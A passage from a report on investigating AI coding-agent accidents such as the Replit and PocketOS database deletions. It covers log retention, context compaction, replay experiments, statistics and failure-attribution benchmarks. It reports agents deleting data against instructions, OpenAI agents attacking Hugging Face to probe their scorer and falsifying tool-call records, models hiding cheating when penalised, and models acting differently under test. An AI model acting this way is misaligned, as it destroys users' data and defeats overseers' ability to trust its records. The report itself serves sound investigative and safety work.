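Some of this information, such as the permissions and settings in force, exists only on the user's side. Ezell and colleagues suggest that vendors ask users for it, as software companies already do with diagnostic reports. They also recommend saving public documentation as it stood on the day of the accident. For instance, an old copy of Railway's documentation made it possible to check what Crane wrote about Railway's tokens.

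### How long the records last

In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. It kept them for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies, and otherwise as the law required. An accidental deletion probably violates no usage policy, so the 30-day default would apply. Vendors revise these terms, so an investigator should check the contract in force on the day of the accident.

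OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the model developer stores nothing by default. Companies have good reason to want this because prompts can contain source code and customer records. But after an accident the developer may have nothing to hand over, and investigators would need a copy held by the agent vendor or the customer to see what the model received. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. They suggest limiting who qualifies for zero retention, mainly to reduce misuse, so the limits would do little to help investigate a mistake by a trustworthy company's agent.

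Evidence on the platform can disappear sooner. The history behind Replit's rollback typically lasted up to seven days, and Railway's undo window lasts 48 hours. A company that discovers a dangerous token will also want to revoke it immediately, and should record what the token could do while people still remember.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period, extend it when someone opens an investigation, and keep logs longer where accidents would be more severe. An agent with write access to production would qualify for longer retention. They also propose redacted logs for incident reports and fuller ones for investigators. Companies already use their own logs to study their failures, but Ezell and colleagues note that they have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

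### Telling three findings apart

Suppose the ticket company's standing instructions include "do not touch the live database", and the agent empties the customers table anyway. The model may have ignored the rule. The scaffold may have dropped the rule from the prompt before the model requested the command. Or the rule may have been in the prompt, but the agent should never have had access to the live database.

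To show that a model ignored a rule when it requested a command, an investigator needs at least the model's full input and output at that step and the exact model version. The vendor's original system prompt isn't enough, because the scaffold may have changed the rest of the input since the session began. The investigator also has to check that the rule covered the command and that no later message from the user lifted the rule.

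To show that the scaffold dropped the rule, the investigator needs the model's input without the rule, an earlier input or settings file that contains it, and the scaffold's record of what it removed. The likely cause is usually compaction, in which the scaffold replaces a long conversation with a summary.

Compaction is particularly bad at preserving prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that users gave before compaction in 44 real coding sessions, as extracted by a language model. The summaries kept about 81% of the constraints. They lost 6.2% of the requirements for features but 36.8% of the exclusions, which are instructions about what not to do or touch. In a separate coding test, the first summary dropped about one of three rules against cheating, even though the scaffold's instructions were to keep constraints. Lost rules never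 came back, because later summaries built on earlier ones.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested an agent that was told to clean up an email inbox but to get the user's approval before deleting anything. None of 100 sessions contained an unauthorised deletion before the context was compacted into a summary, but 30 did afterwards, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the condition. When the user's next message restated it, 13 sessions still contained unauthorised deletions. The condition was therefore missing from the agent's input for some deletions and present for others, and an investigator could tell which only by looking at that input.

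Finding that a rule was missing doesn't prove that its absence caused the failure, either. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested seven models on tasks governed by a written policy. No runs violated the policy when it was in full view, but 30% did after one compaction. One model violated the policy in 60% of runs when given a summary that omitted it, and in none when the policy was put back. This is strong evidence that the omission raised the risk, but the model still behaved acceptably in 40% of the runs without the policy. The tests were also fairly short, so they don't show that a model will follow a visible rule after a week of work.

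The effect of compaction also depends on the kind of rule. Violations of policies specific to one organisation rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for safety norms the models had learned in training. Lemkin's code freeze was specific to one organisation, so it was the kind more vulnerable to compaction.

People can easily settle on compaction as the explanation, as a case from February 2026 shows. Summer Yue, whose account Willison (2026) reproduces, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but take no action until she said so, and it began deleting emails anyway. She said compaction had lost her instruction. That is plausible, but her screenshot shows her typing "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" while the deletions continue, and the loss of an earlier instruction can't explain why those messages had no effect. The scaffold may have held them until the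 model finished its current work, or the model may have received them and carried on, and the scaffold's log would show which happened.

The finding about access can be true alongside either of the others, but it requires different records. The investigator needs to know what the credential could do that day, how the agent obtained it, and whether the platform's audit log shows that credential on the destructive request. They also need evidence of what access was intended, preferably from before the accident, because people may remember their intentions differently once the data is gone. In the Kiro case, a description of the engineer's role written before the outage would show what permissions Amazon had expected the role to have.

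### What the two confessions can prove

An agent's confession is a reply written after the fact, not a record of why it acted, although Crane wrote that the PocketOS agent had gone "on the record, in writing". When a user asks an agent to explain itself, the scaffold sends the model the conversation, or what remains of it after compaction, with the new question at the end. The model produces a reply that fits that text. It has no separate store of its reasons, so it works largely from text that anyone with the trace could read. The model may be better than an outsider at guessing why it produced a command, but nothing in this process checks the guess.

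The question also influences the agent's answer. Goedecke writes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin berated Replit's agent and even asked it for a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support staff. He had asked for remorse, so we can learn little from its appearance in the reply.

A model loses nothing by confessing, so the usual reason for believing a confession, that a person rarely invents something that makes them look worse, doesn't apply to it. Errors in the Replit agent's account made its conduct look worse than it was. Fortune (2025) quotes it as writing "I destroyed months of work in seconds", but Lemkin had started the project only eight days earlier. The agent also falsely claimed that the data was beyond recovery.

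Parts of the agent's explanation could still be true. Investigators could use logs to confirm that a query came back empty, that the destructive command followed, and that nobody had approved it, but not that the agent "panicked". That word adds nothing to the sequence of events if it only means that a hasty command followed an unexpected result. If it means that something like fear caused the command, the agent's reply is the only evidence for it.

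The PocketOS confession, which Crane published at length, contains more claims that an investigator could check. The agent wrote that Crane had never asked it to delete anything, and his messages would show whether he had. It also wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether the volume was shared between environments. The trace of its tool calls would show whether it had done either. An investigator could also check the recorded prompt for the rule the agent quoted. Crane says only that the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's published system prompt and his own project rules.

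The agent's claim to have "violated every principle I was given" is too sweeping, since the one system rule it quoted was about git commands. The most important claim for Anthropic is that the agent guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and this is the hardest to verify. It is credible if the trace contains the same assumption in text written before the deletion request. If the assumption first appears in the confession, the model may have produced it afterwards because it makes sense of what happened.

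The confession also omits the token and how the agent found it. Someone who relied on the confession alone would conclude the model had been careless and would miss the excessive permissions and Railway's failure to delay the deletion.

Some press coverage made it unclear who made these statements. Jacobs introduced the agent's words with "Crane wrote", which presented a model's output as a human witness's testimony. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* was more careful and warned readers that the chatbot had supplied some of the details.

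### Whether reasoning text reflects what drove the output

Many models write out reasoning before they answer or act, which researchers call a chain of thought. Its clear advantage over an explanation given afterward is that the model produced it before the accident and before anyone questioned what the model did. It may still be a poor guide to why the model acted, because text can be persuasive without being faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it correctly describes the computation behind the output, which requires, among other things, that the stated steps affected the result.

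Researchers commonly test explanations by asking a model the same question with and without a hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 that models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models trained to reason at length even denied seeing a hint that they had demonstrably used.

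*Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the written steps. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in which a model makes a mistake in its written reasoning, then reaches the right answer without correcting the text. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes these as "silent error corrections".

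More recent findings are mixed. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though the comparison used only one kind of hint, which encouraged the models to agree with the user. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

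For an accident like PocketOS's, this suggests giving more weight to what the reasoning text mentions than to what it leaves out. If the agent wrote "this only affects staging" before sending the request, that assumption probably played some part, though it could have been a justification for a choice already made. A misleading file name or error message could have influenced the agent even if the text never mentions it. The reasoning text is also likely to be better evidence about a long search for a credential, where the model had to keep track of its steps, than about a single short command it could have produced without reasoning.

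*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) offers a reason why a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. Training rewards the model for reaching the right answer, which it can do without following the reasoning it writes down. An explanation written after an accident has even less to keep it accurate, because the task it could have helped with is over.

An investigator can also test the agent's stated reason. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors that the model identified as decisive in its reasoning and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) proposes a way to trace an action back to parts of the agent's recorded context, such as stored memories, tool results and earlier reasoning. Both methods need records of the original run.

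### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment but used free credits, worth roughly $400,000, for OpenAI's models.

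The team had far better records than anyone outside the companies has had for Replit or PocketOS. It studied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning text, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. It also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. It couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to ask for data.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a larger set covering agents that had interacted with the board, whether or not they had joined the attack, and this led METR to revise its report substantially. To check how complete the new set was, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. It estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

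Even raw transcripts were not fully reliable. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had falsified, so the transcripts didn't match what had actually run. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A coding agent that merely deletes a table is unlikely to have falsified its transcript. Still, these cases are a good reason to compare the transcript with the platform's own log, which the agent is less likely to be able to alter.

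METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored their test worked. It based this partly on the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model labelled the motives in that reasoning and could give each agent several. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scoring program, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs, and 21 as interested in helping other agents. When asked for each agent's primary motive, the model chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and said the two leading motives were often hard to separate.

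The reasoning text showed more clearly whether the agents knew the attack was out of bounds. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". This is much better evidence that a model disregarded a known limit than a later apology would be.

Some of the stated reasons could also be checked. Many agents wrote that their tasks were impossible, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs couldn't be exploited in the required way. Agents also wrote that the scoring program would read their transcripts, which METR understands to be wrong. They may still have described their motives accurately, since a mistaken belief can influence behaviour.

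The agents made little apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, even while trying to falsify records of their actions. METR wasn't sure why, but noted that OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning text. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), which found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. An investigator therefore needs to know how a developer trained a model before deciding how far to rely on its reasoning.

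METR's own analysis had a similar weakness. The transcripts were too long to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but the team wasn't confident they would have noticed.

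OpenAI also set the inquiry's dates, agreed the seven questions in advance, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says it flagged every redaction it knows of that was important to its conclusions. It stands by its findings, but acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when making some drafting decisions.

The inquiry didn't cover how the behaviour arose. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed requests on the board, but METR had no mandate to pursue this. METR also couldn't question the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced this kind of misbehaviour and whether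 the developer's fixes would address it. METR says this work could take weeks or months.

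## How can an investigator test which layer made the difference?

A trace records a single run, so it can show that the ticket company's model requested a command to delete the customers table, but not whether another model would have done the same or whether this model usually does something harmless. To find out, an investigator can replay the session, running the agent repeatedly from the recorded starting point with one component changed, and count how often the failure recurs.

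Investigators need to count results over repeated runs because the same agent can behave differently on identical input. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time with nothing changed. The developer may then be unable to tell a real defect from an unlucky sample or a temporary condition in the environment. A single successful rerun is therefore very weak evidence, whichever component the investigator changed.

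### Rebuilding the accident

The investigator starts by restoring the original state in an isolated copy, which is possible only if someone kept the records. For the ticket company, that state consists of the database and code just before the request to "tidy up the customers table", the standing instructions, and the conversation up to that point, including any summary the scaffold had made of it.

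The copy must not be able to reach live systems. A faithful copy of PocketOS's files would have included the Railway token, and an agent that found it could have sent Railway another deletion request. The investigator has to replace every live credential with one that grants the same permissions, but only on the copy, and replace outside services with stand-ins. The stand-ins should behave as those services did on the day of the incident. If the stand-in for Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours, the replay would test the repaired platform instead of the one PocketOS used.

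Next, the investigator fixes the exact model, its randomness setting, the scaffold release, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the approval mode. They should also decide in advance what counts as a failure. They should count attempted and completed deletions separately, because the table survives both when the agent never tries to delete it and when something blocks the attempt.

Then the investigator runs the original setup many times. If the deletion recurs in, say, 6 of 100 runs, that rate is the baseline for comparison. If it never recurs, the copy may lack something that mattered, or the failure may be rare. One accident doesn't show that a failure is common, because people hear about the session that went wrong and not about the thousands that went well.

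For rare failures, the investigator can start later, by giving the model the recorded input from just before the destructive command and asking only for its next step. Each replay takes little enough compute to repeat thousands of times. But the earlier steps are fixed, so this method can't show whether another model would have reached that point. For PocketOS, a replay that began after the agent had found the token would test its decision to delete the volume, but not its earlier decision to look for a token.

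### Changing one layer at a time

After establishing a baseline, the investigator swaps in another model and keeps everything else the same. This can be difficult because models don't all accept the same settings. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for auditing agents, tested five models, but only after correcting how its software handled GPT-5's output limit and a setting that Anthropic's models no longer accepted. Without such corrections, an investigator could mistake a scaffold fault for a model fault.

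The investigator then puts the original model back and changes only the scaffold or prompt, for example by restoring a rule that compaction had dropped or by switching on a check. A smaller change is more informative. The vendor's latest release might stop the deletions, but it may contain dozens of changes, and the test wouldn't show which one mattered. Next, the investigator restores the scaffold and changes only the permissions, leaving combinations of changes until last.

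*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that uses this method. The system improves a food-delivery platform's customer-service model by learning from the model's failures. After confirming a failure, it collects the trace, the tool results, and the instructions and tool definitions the model had received, along with recent changes to them. Where feasible, it then replays the failure, varying the model, the written instructions, and the tools or harness independently. Failures it attributes to the model become training material, and engineers fix the rest.

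If the replay can't isolate the cause, the system keeps a "multi-cause or unknown" label. Jiang and colleagues want to avoid blaming the model for a broken tool, because training would then teach the model to work around the tool, which would stay broken. They also don't conclude that an instruction change caused a failure just because it came shortly before. Similarly, an investigator shouldn't conclude that a scaffold update caused a coding accident just because it arrived the week before.

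Another of their rules is less suited to accidents. If the earliest defect in a conversation belongs to a tool or another component, the system sends the case to the engineers even if the model made mistakes later, on the grounds that the model was then working from a corrupted state. This keeps doubtful examples out of the training data. But the PocketOS deletion began with a credential mismatch. If that mismatch was a fault in the setup, an investigator following this rule would not consider the model's decision to delete a volume.

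*CARE* is good evidence that a company can build controlled replay into its routine, but not that the resulting attributions are correct. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't report attribution accuracy. They also don't say how often replay was feasible or how often the unknown label applied, and their list of causes has no category for permissions. The share of simulated conversations with a confirmed fault fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five rounds of training, which suggests that many of the cases sent to training were useful. However, engineers also changed the harness during that period, so Jiang and colleagues warn against crediting the trend to the model alone.

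An investigator can alternate runs of the original and changed setups. If all of one ran on Monday and all of the other on Friday, anything else that changed during the week could affect the comparison. One team dealt with this problem when comparing its new model with the old one by having both serve customers at the same time in the same harness.

### What a hundred runs can show

Suppose the ticket company replays its accident with these invented results. The original setup deletes the customers table in 6 of 100 runs. The same setup with another model deletes it in 1 of 100. With the original model and an added confirmation step for deletions, no run deletes it.

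Six deletions against one is weak evidence that the other model is less prone to delete the table. If the two models were equally prone to do so, each of the seven deletions would be about as likely to fall in one group as in the other, like a coin toss. Six or more of seven tosses land on the same side in 16 of the 128 possible sequences, or 12.5% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which calculates this probability exactly for two groups of 100, gives 11.8%.

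A gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight even if the models were equally dangerous. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that chance is below one in twenty. The result favours the other model, but it is too weak to conclude that the original model made the difference.

The result doesn't show that the models are equally safe either. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, is about 2% to 13% for the original model and almost zero to about 5% for the other. More runs would narrow both intervals. If the proportions stayed the same over 200 runs each, the counts would be 12 and 2, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. If the true rates are 6% and 1%, the investigator needs roughly 250 runs of each model for an 80% chance of a significant result. They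 should choose the number beforehand, because adding runs until the difference looks significant produces false differences too often.

The setup with the confirmation step did better, with zero deletions against six. If the step made no difference, a gap at least this large would have a probability of about 3% under Fisher's test, so the investigator can reasonably conclude that the step helped, but not that it eliminated the problem. If the true deletion rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no deletions in 100 runs is (1 − *p*)^100. A setup that deletes the table in 3% of runs would therefore have about a 4.8% chance of showing no deletions in the test.

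Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* runs without a failure. If the ticket company's engineers made 1,000 such requests a year, 100 replays without a failure would be compatible with up to about 30 lost tables a year.

The same arithmetic gives the number of runs needed to see a rare failure. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.99^*n*. This reaches 95% when *n* is 299, so the investigator needs about 300 runs. With only 100 runs, there is a 37% chance of missing it.

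The zero also depends on who answered the confirmation prompts. An investigator who programs the replay to refuse every deletion guarantees that result. If the ticket company's engineers were no more careful than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, about five of six requests to delete the table would still go through. If the log records six attempts and six refusals, the person at the prompt saved the data. If it records no attempts, either the result was chance or something about the new step, such as a tool description that mentions confirmation, changed which actions the model attempted.

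All of these figures describe one starting point, so a hundred replays of the same request don't measure the model's failure rate across the ticket company's ordinary work.

### Why the permission test is different

If the investigator replaces the agent's database role with one that cannot delete anything, the table will survive every run. This follows from how the database enforces roles, so 300 replays are unnecessary. One harmless test deletion is enough to confirm that the role is configured correctly.

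The conclusion holds whichever model is running, so an investigator can't use it to judge how likely the model is to attempt a deletion. No tables would be lost whether the model requested a deletion in every run or never requested one. To measure that tendency, the investigator has to count the requests that the database refused.

The deduction also covers only the credential that changed. Finding out what the model does after a refusal again takes an experiment. It may report the problem and stop, or it may search the folder for another key, as the PocketOS agent did after its credential mismatch. If the folder holds a second key with full rights, the table could still be lost. A permission replay should therefore continue after the refusal.

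Investigators can also read too much into a successful permission test. Removing delete access prevents every deletion, so the test would implicate permissions in every such case, even when the agent needed that access for its job, as in the database repair that ended with 22 empty tables. The access was a but-for cause, but whether granting it was a mistake depends on what the task required and whether a separate copy would have worked as well.

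### When layers fail only in combination

Changing one component at a time can mislead when one component's effect depends on another. In this invented example, two models and two scaffolds each run 100 times, and the table gives the number of runs that ended in a deletion.

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 6 |

Perhaps each model misreads a different scaffold's summaries of long conversations. Each model fails in 3% of runs when averaged over the two scaffolds, and each scaffold has the same failure rate when averaged over the two models. The danger comes from particular pairings of model and scaffold, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

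Suppose the accident involved model A and scaffold X. The deletions might stop when the scaffold's vendor swaps in model B, or when the model's developer keeps model A and swaps in scaffold Y. Each company would have run an honest test, and each could blame the other's product. An investigator would have to test the fourth combination, model B with scaffold Y, to find that swapping both brings the deletions back.

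When either of two faults is enough to cause the loss, as in Sharma's simulations, no single change prevents it, and an investigator can find the causes only by combining changes.

Testing combinations takes many runs. Three layers with two versions each make eight combinations, or 2,400 runs at 300 per combination. Detecting an interaction also takes about twice as many runs per combination as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because the calculation compares four uncertain rates instead of two. Each extra comparison also makes a chance result more likely. When runs are limited, it makes sense to test the combinations that a plausible mechanism suggests and to use *CARE*'s "multi-cause or unknown" label for whatever remains.

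### When the original conditions are gone

The original model may no longer be available, as with the deactivated research model that METR couldn't question. A newer model from the same family isn't a fair substitute, since the developer may have trained it to avoid the behaviour under investigation. Replays with a substitute can still show whether a check in the scaffold works, and the deduction about permissions still holds, but investigators can't measure the original model's failure rate unless the developer keeps a copy.

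A provider can also update the service behind a model's name without announcing it, so the investigator may unknowingly compare two versions. Alternating the runs helps, as does repeating the baseline at the end, but the repeated baseline will reveal only large changes. If the difference between 6 and 1 in 100 runs could be chance, so could a baseline drift from 6 to 3.

If the accident destroyed the data, the last backup may be a day older than the table the agent saw. Temporary conditions are even harder to recreate because there may be no record of them. If a brief fault in the query tool caused the empty result that Replit's agent reported, a copy with a working tool would never reproduce it. The investigator can simulate the fault by making the tool return an empty result, and count how often the model responds by running a destructive command. That would show whether the suspected sequence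 is plausible, though not that it happened to Lemkin.

Finally, the model may behave differently in a copy. Invented customers, missing traffic and stand-in services could all indicate that nothing real is at stake. Models can detect such signs, as the agents that METR studied wrote in their reasoning about how the test would score them. This could bias a replay in either direction, because a model might act more carefully when it appears to be under test, or delete data more readily when the data looks fake. The investigator can make the copy more realistic and search the reasoning text for remarks about testing, though finding none is only mildly reassuring. Comparing setups doesn't fully solve the problem either, since one model may recognise a copy more often than another.

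### Finding the decisive step automatically

Replay is slow, and Huo and colleagues note that a wrong decision at step 7 of a long session may become visible only at step 50. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search for the step that caused the failure, which comes before replay. They give a language model, called a judge, the trace of a failed run and ask it to identify that step.

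The best-known early test is the Who&When dataset from 2025, which contains 184 failed runs by two multi-agent systems, with each run labelled with its first decisive error. Its creators tried three methods with poor results: showing the judge the whole trace at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly halving the part to be searched. *AgenTracer* reports that leading reasoning models are generally less than 10% accurate at this task. Its small model, trained on failures labelled through replay and planted faults, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

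*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes the dataset as small and lacking in variety, with decisive errors that tend to come early. Coding runs may differ. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) collected 486 failures, including 86 long runs on software tasks, and found that the critical error often came in the middle or later. Three people labelled each run. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.91 for customer-service tasks but only 0.67 for the software tasks, which averaged about 120 steps. If people disagree this often about which step was decisive, a judge can't be expected to match a single answer every time.

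A 2026 successor, *Who&When Pro*, avoids this problem by creating the failures. Its pipeline exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, then injects an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the cases where the injected error turned success into failure, so the cause of each failure is known in advance. The pipeline produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, with labels for the responsible agent, the decisive step and the type of error.

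However, planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text-based game for 30 steps. GPT-4.1 identified the faulty step 58.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 did slightly worse. A simple classifier that looked at the words of each step in isolation was right every time. Either the planted mistakes were obvious when read alone or the injection had left traces in the wording, but the tests couldn't show which.

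An even cruder clue was that the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs. Small judges that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored nearly 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the trained judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9. A company that bought an automated investigator based on its benchmark score could easily get one that had learned this clue.

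Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted errors with mistakes agents made naturally. The table shows how often each method identified the step where the failure began.

| Method | Planted errors (108) | Natural errors (55) | All (163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that sees one step | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |
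| Classifier trained on a model's internal activity | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |

The classifier in the last row scores highest overall, but it does much worse than the two language models on natural errors, the column that matters most for accidents. Even the language models are right only a little more than half the time on those errors. The natural sample is small, and all the coding failures were planted, so a judge's accuracy on real coding mistakes remains uncertain. Newer models may do better. The scoring is also strict, because it marks a judge wrong for naming a different but equally defensible step.

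These scores are good enough for deciding where to look first. DoVer, a method that Xu and Gao mention, tests the judge's answer by editing the step identified as the cause of the failure and rerunning the agent to see whether it now succeeds.

### Why naming a step does not name a layer

Suppose a perfect judge examined the ticket company's trace and identified the request to delete the customers table as the decisive step. The investigator would then know when the session went wrong. But the model, the scaffold and the permissions can all affect that step, so the investigator still wouldn't know whether the model tends to make such requests, whether the scaffold had dropped a rule from the prompt, or why the key allowed the deletion.

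Xu and Gao explain that *Who&When Pro* plants an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. The model and the permissions stay the same, so in this report's terms the prompt made the difference. But the benchmark's correct answer is the step at which the agent then went wrong, so a judge could score 100% without identifying what the researchers had changed.

Naming the responsible agent doesn't help much either, because an "agent" in a multi-agent system is usually a role, such as planner or coder. Both systems behind the original Who&When dataset used GPT-4o as their base model, so blaming one agent instead of another couldn't show that a different model was needed.

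Researchers may also exclude failures caused by other layers before judging begins. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs of tool-using agents and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. That is reasonable when the aim is to find an agent's mistakes, but an accident investigator who looked for the agent's worst step in those 12 runs would be misled.

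*Verifying the Verifiers* comes closer to separating layers by examining whether a failure on a software engineering benchmark was the agent's fault or was caused by a defect in the task. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly, at 0.929 on a similar scale. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests in an isolated environment, reached 0.833. Weaker judges tended to blame the task for the agent's mistakes. The result is encouraging, but the judges chose between only two broad explanations, and accident investigators have to divide the second among the scaffold, the platform and the permissions.

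### AgentAudit's attribution report

*AgentAudit*, which Nag and colleagues developed under an Indian government internship programme, is designed to identify more than the step where a run failed. It reads the finished trace and scores ten aspects of the run, including planning, memory, tool selection and security. It then produces a failure attribution report with a primary cause, any secondary causes, the affected components, an explanation and a confidence value. The possible causes include bad planning, a failed tool and an attack hidden in a document.

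It is sensible to allow several causes and to distinguish a tool that returned a wrong answer from a model that misreported a right one. But most of the categories are stages of a task rather than layers that someone could repair. A "tool selection" failure could mean that the model chose badly or that the scaffold described the tools badly. No category covers excessive permissions, so a report on a case like PocketOS could describe the agent's bad choice of tool but omit the overly permissive token that made it disastrous.

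The evidence that the attributions are correct is thin. Nag and colleagues ran five models once on each of nine tasks, or 45 runs in total. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every run, including its own, and received the highest average score. The researchers disclose both limitations. The confidence values for the ten scores reflect agreement among the system's own checks, which could agree and all be wrong. Nag and colleagues don't show that the system's confidence in an attribution is any better founded.

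Several tasks contained a planted attack, which would have allowed a partial check of the diagnoses. On the task with a poisoned memory, *AgentAudit* gave the main cause of failure as "alignment" for one model and "planner" for another. Where the attacker had tampered with a tool, it gave "planner" and "tool invocation". These answers could be right, since a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the attack, but Nag and colleagues don't report comparing them with the planted attacks.

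Some of the results are hard to reconcile. The trip-planning task was a control with no attack. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 and 90 on it, yet *AgentAudit* put both in its "unsafe compliance" class, which it defines as understanding a malicious instruction and carrying it out.

*AgentAudit* also relies on information that is rarely available after a real accident. Each test task comes with a hidden correct answer and an expected sequence of tool calls. Nobody had written such a sequence for fixing PocketOS's credential mismatch before the agent tried. And because the system only reads traces, it can't test its explanation by changing a component and rerunning the agent. A convincing validation would involve planting known faults in the model's instructions, the scaffold and the permissions, then measuring how often the system identified the right fault. Until someone does that, an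 investigator can use the primary cause it reports to choose the first replay, but shouldn't record that cause as a finding.

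## Which layer fails most often across many cases?

Many organisations will never have the records to replay an accident, so they may want to know which layer is usually at fault. Several groups have collected incidents and counted their causes, and others have run agents thousands of times under controlled conditions. Users' complaints point mostly to the model, while the controlled tests suggest a larger role for the scaffold and the situation. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group chose its cases.

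### Cyera's 188 cases

Cyera's research article *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data-security software, including a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if companies come to see agents as a danger they need help controlling.

The number doesn't show which layer failed. Ruling out an attacker still leaves the model, the scaffold, the platform and the permissions as possible causes. The title also blames the agent from the start. That description would fit the PocketOS deletion, although a narrower token or a 48-hour delay would also have saved the data.

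The total also depends on what counts as a case. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites another catalogue in which 92 of 487 records are safety failures without an attacker. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports 547 confirmed failures from public issue trackers alone. These two academic studies are more useful for comparing layers because both teams explain in detail how they found cases and assigned causes.

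### Complaints in issue trackers

Al Hasan and Biswas used a vote among three language models to narrow 16,586 GitHub issues to 789 that appeared to describe safety failures, and human reviewers confirmed 547. In 221 of these the agent broke an explicit constraint, in 134 it destroyed code, data or files, and in 100 it bypassed an access control. One issue could count in several categories.

The most common contributing factor, found in 244 issues, was that the agent put its main task ahead of the user's constraints. Al Hasan and Biswas think this is plausibly a limit of the model. They link two other factors, misconfigured tools (134 issues) and failure to retrieve the right context (105), more closely to the scaffold.

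The model seems to fail most often, but the way the researchers gathered their cases favours that answer. They began with 19 systems and dropped six agent frameworks because those issue trackers mostly contained tool-level and usage problems "rather than failures of the underlying AI models". Because this removed most tool faults at the start, the study can't show that they are rare. The researchers describe the 13 repositories they kept as belonging to models, but these include Claude Code, which is a scaffold.

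Issue reports also rarely include a trace. A user who wrote a rule and saw the agent break it usually can't tell whether the model failed to follow the rule or compaction had removed it from the context. The annotators agreed almost perfectly in two calibration tests, but they could agree on what a complaint described and still be wrong about its cause.

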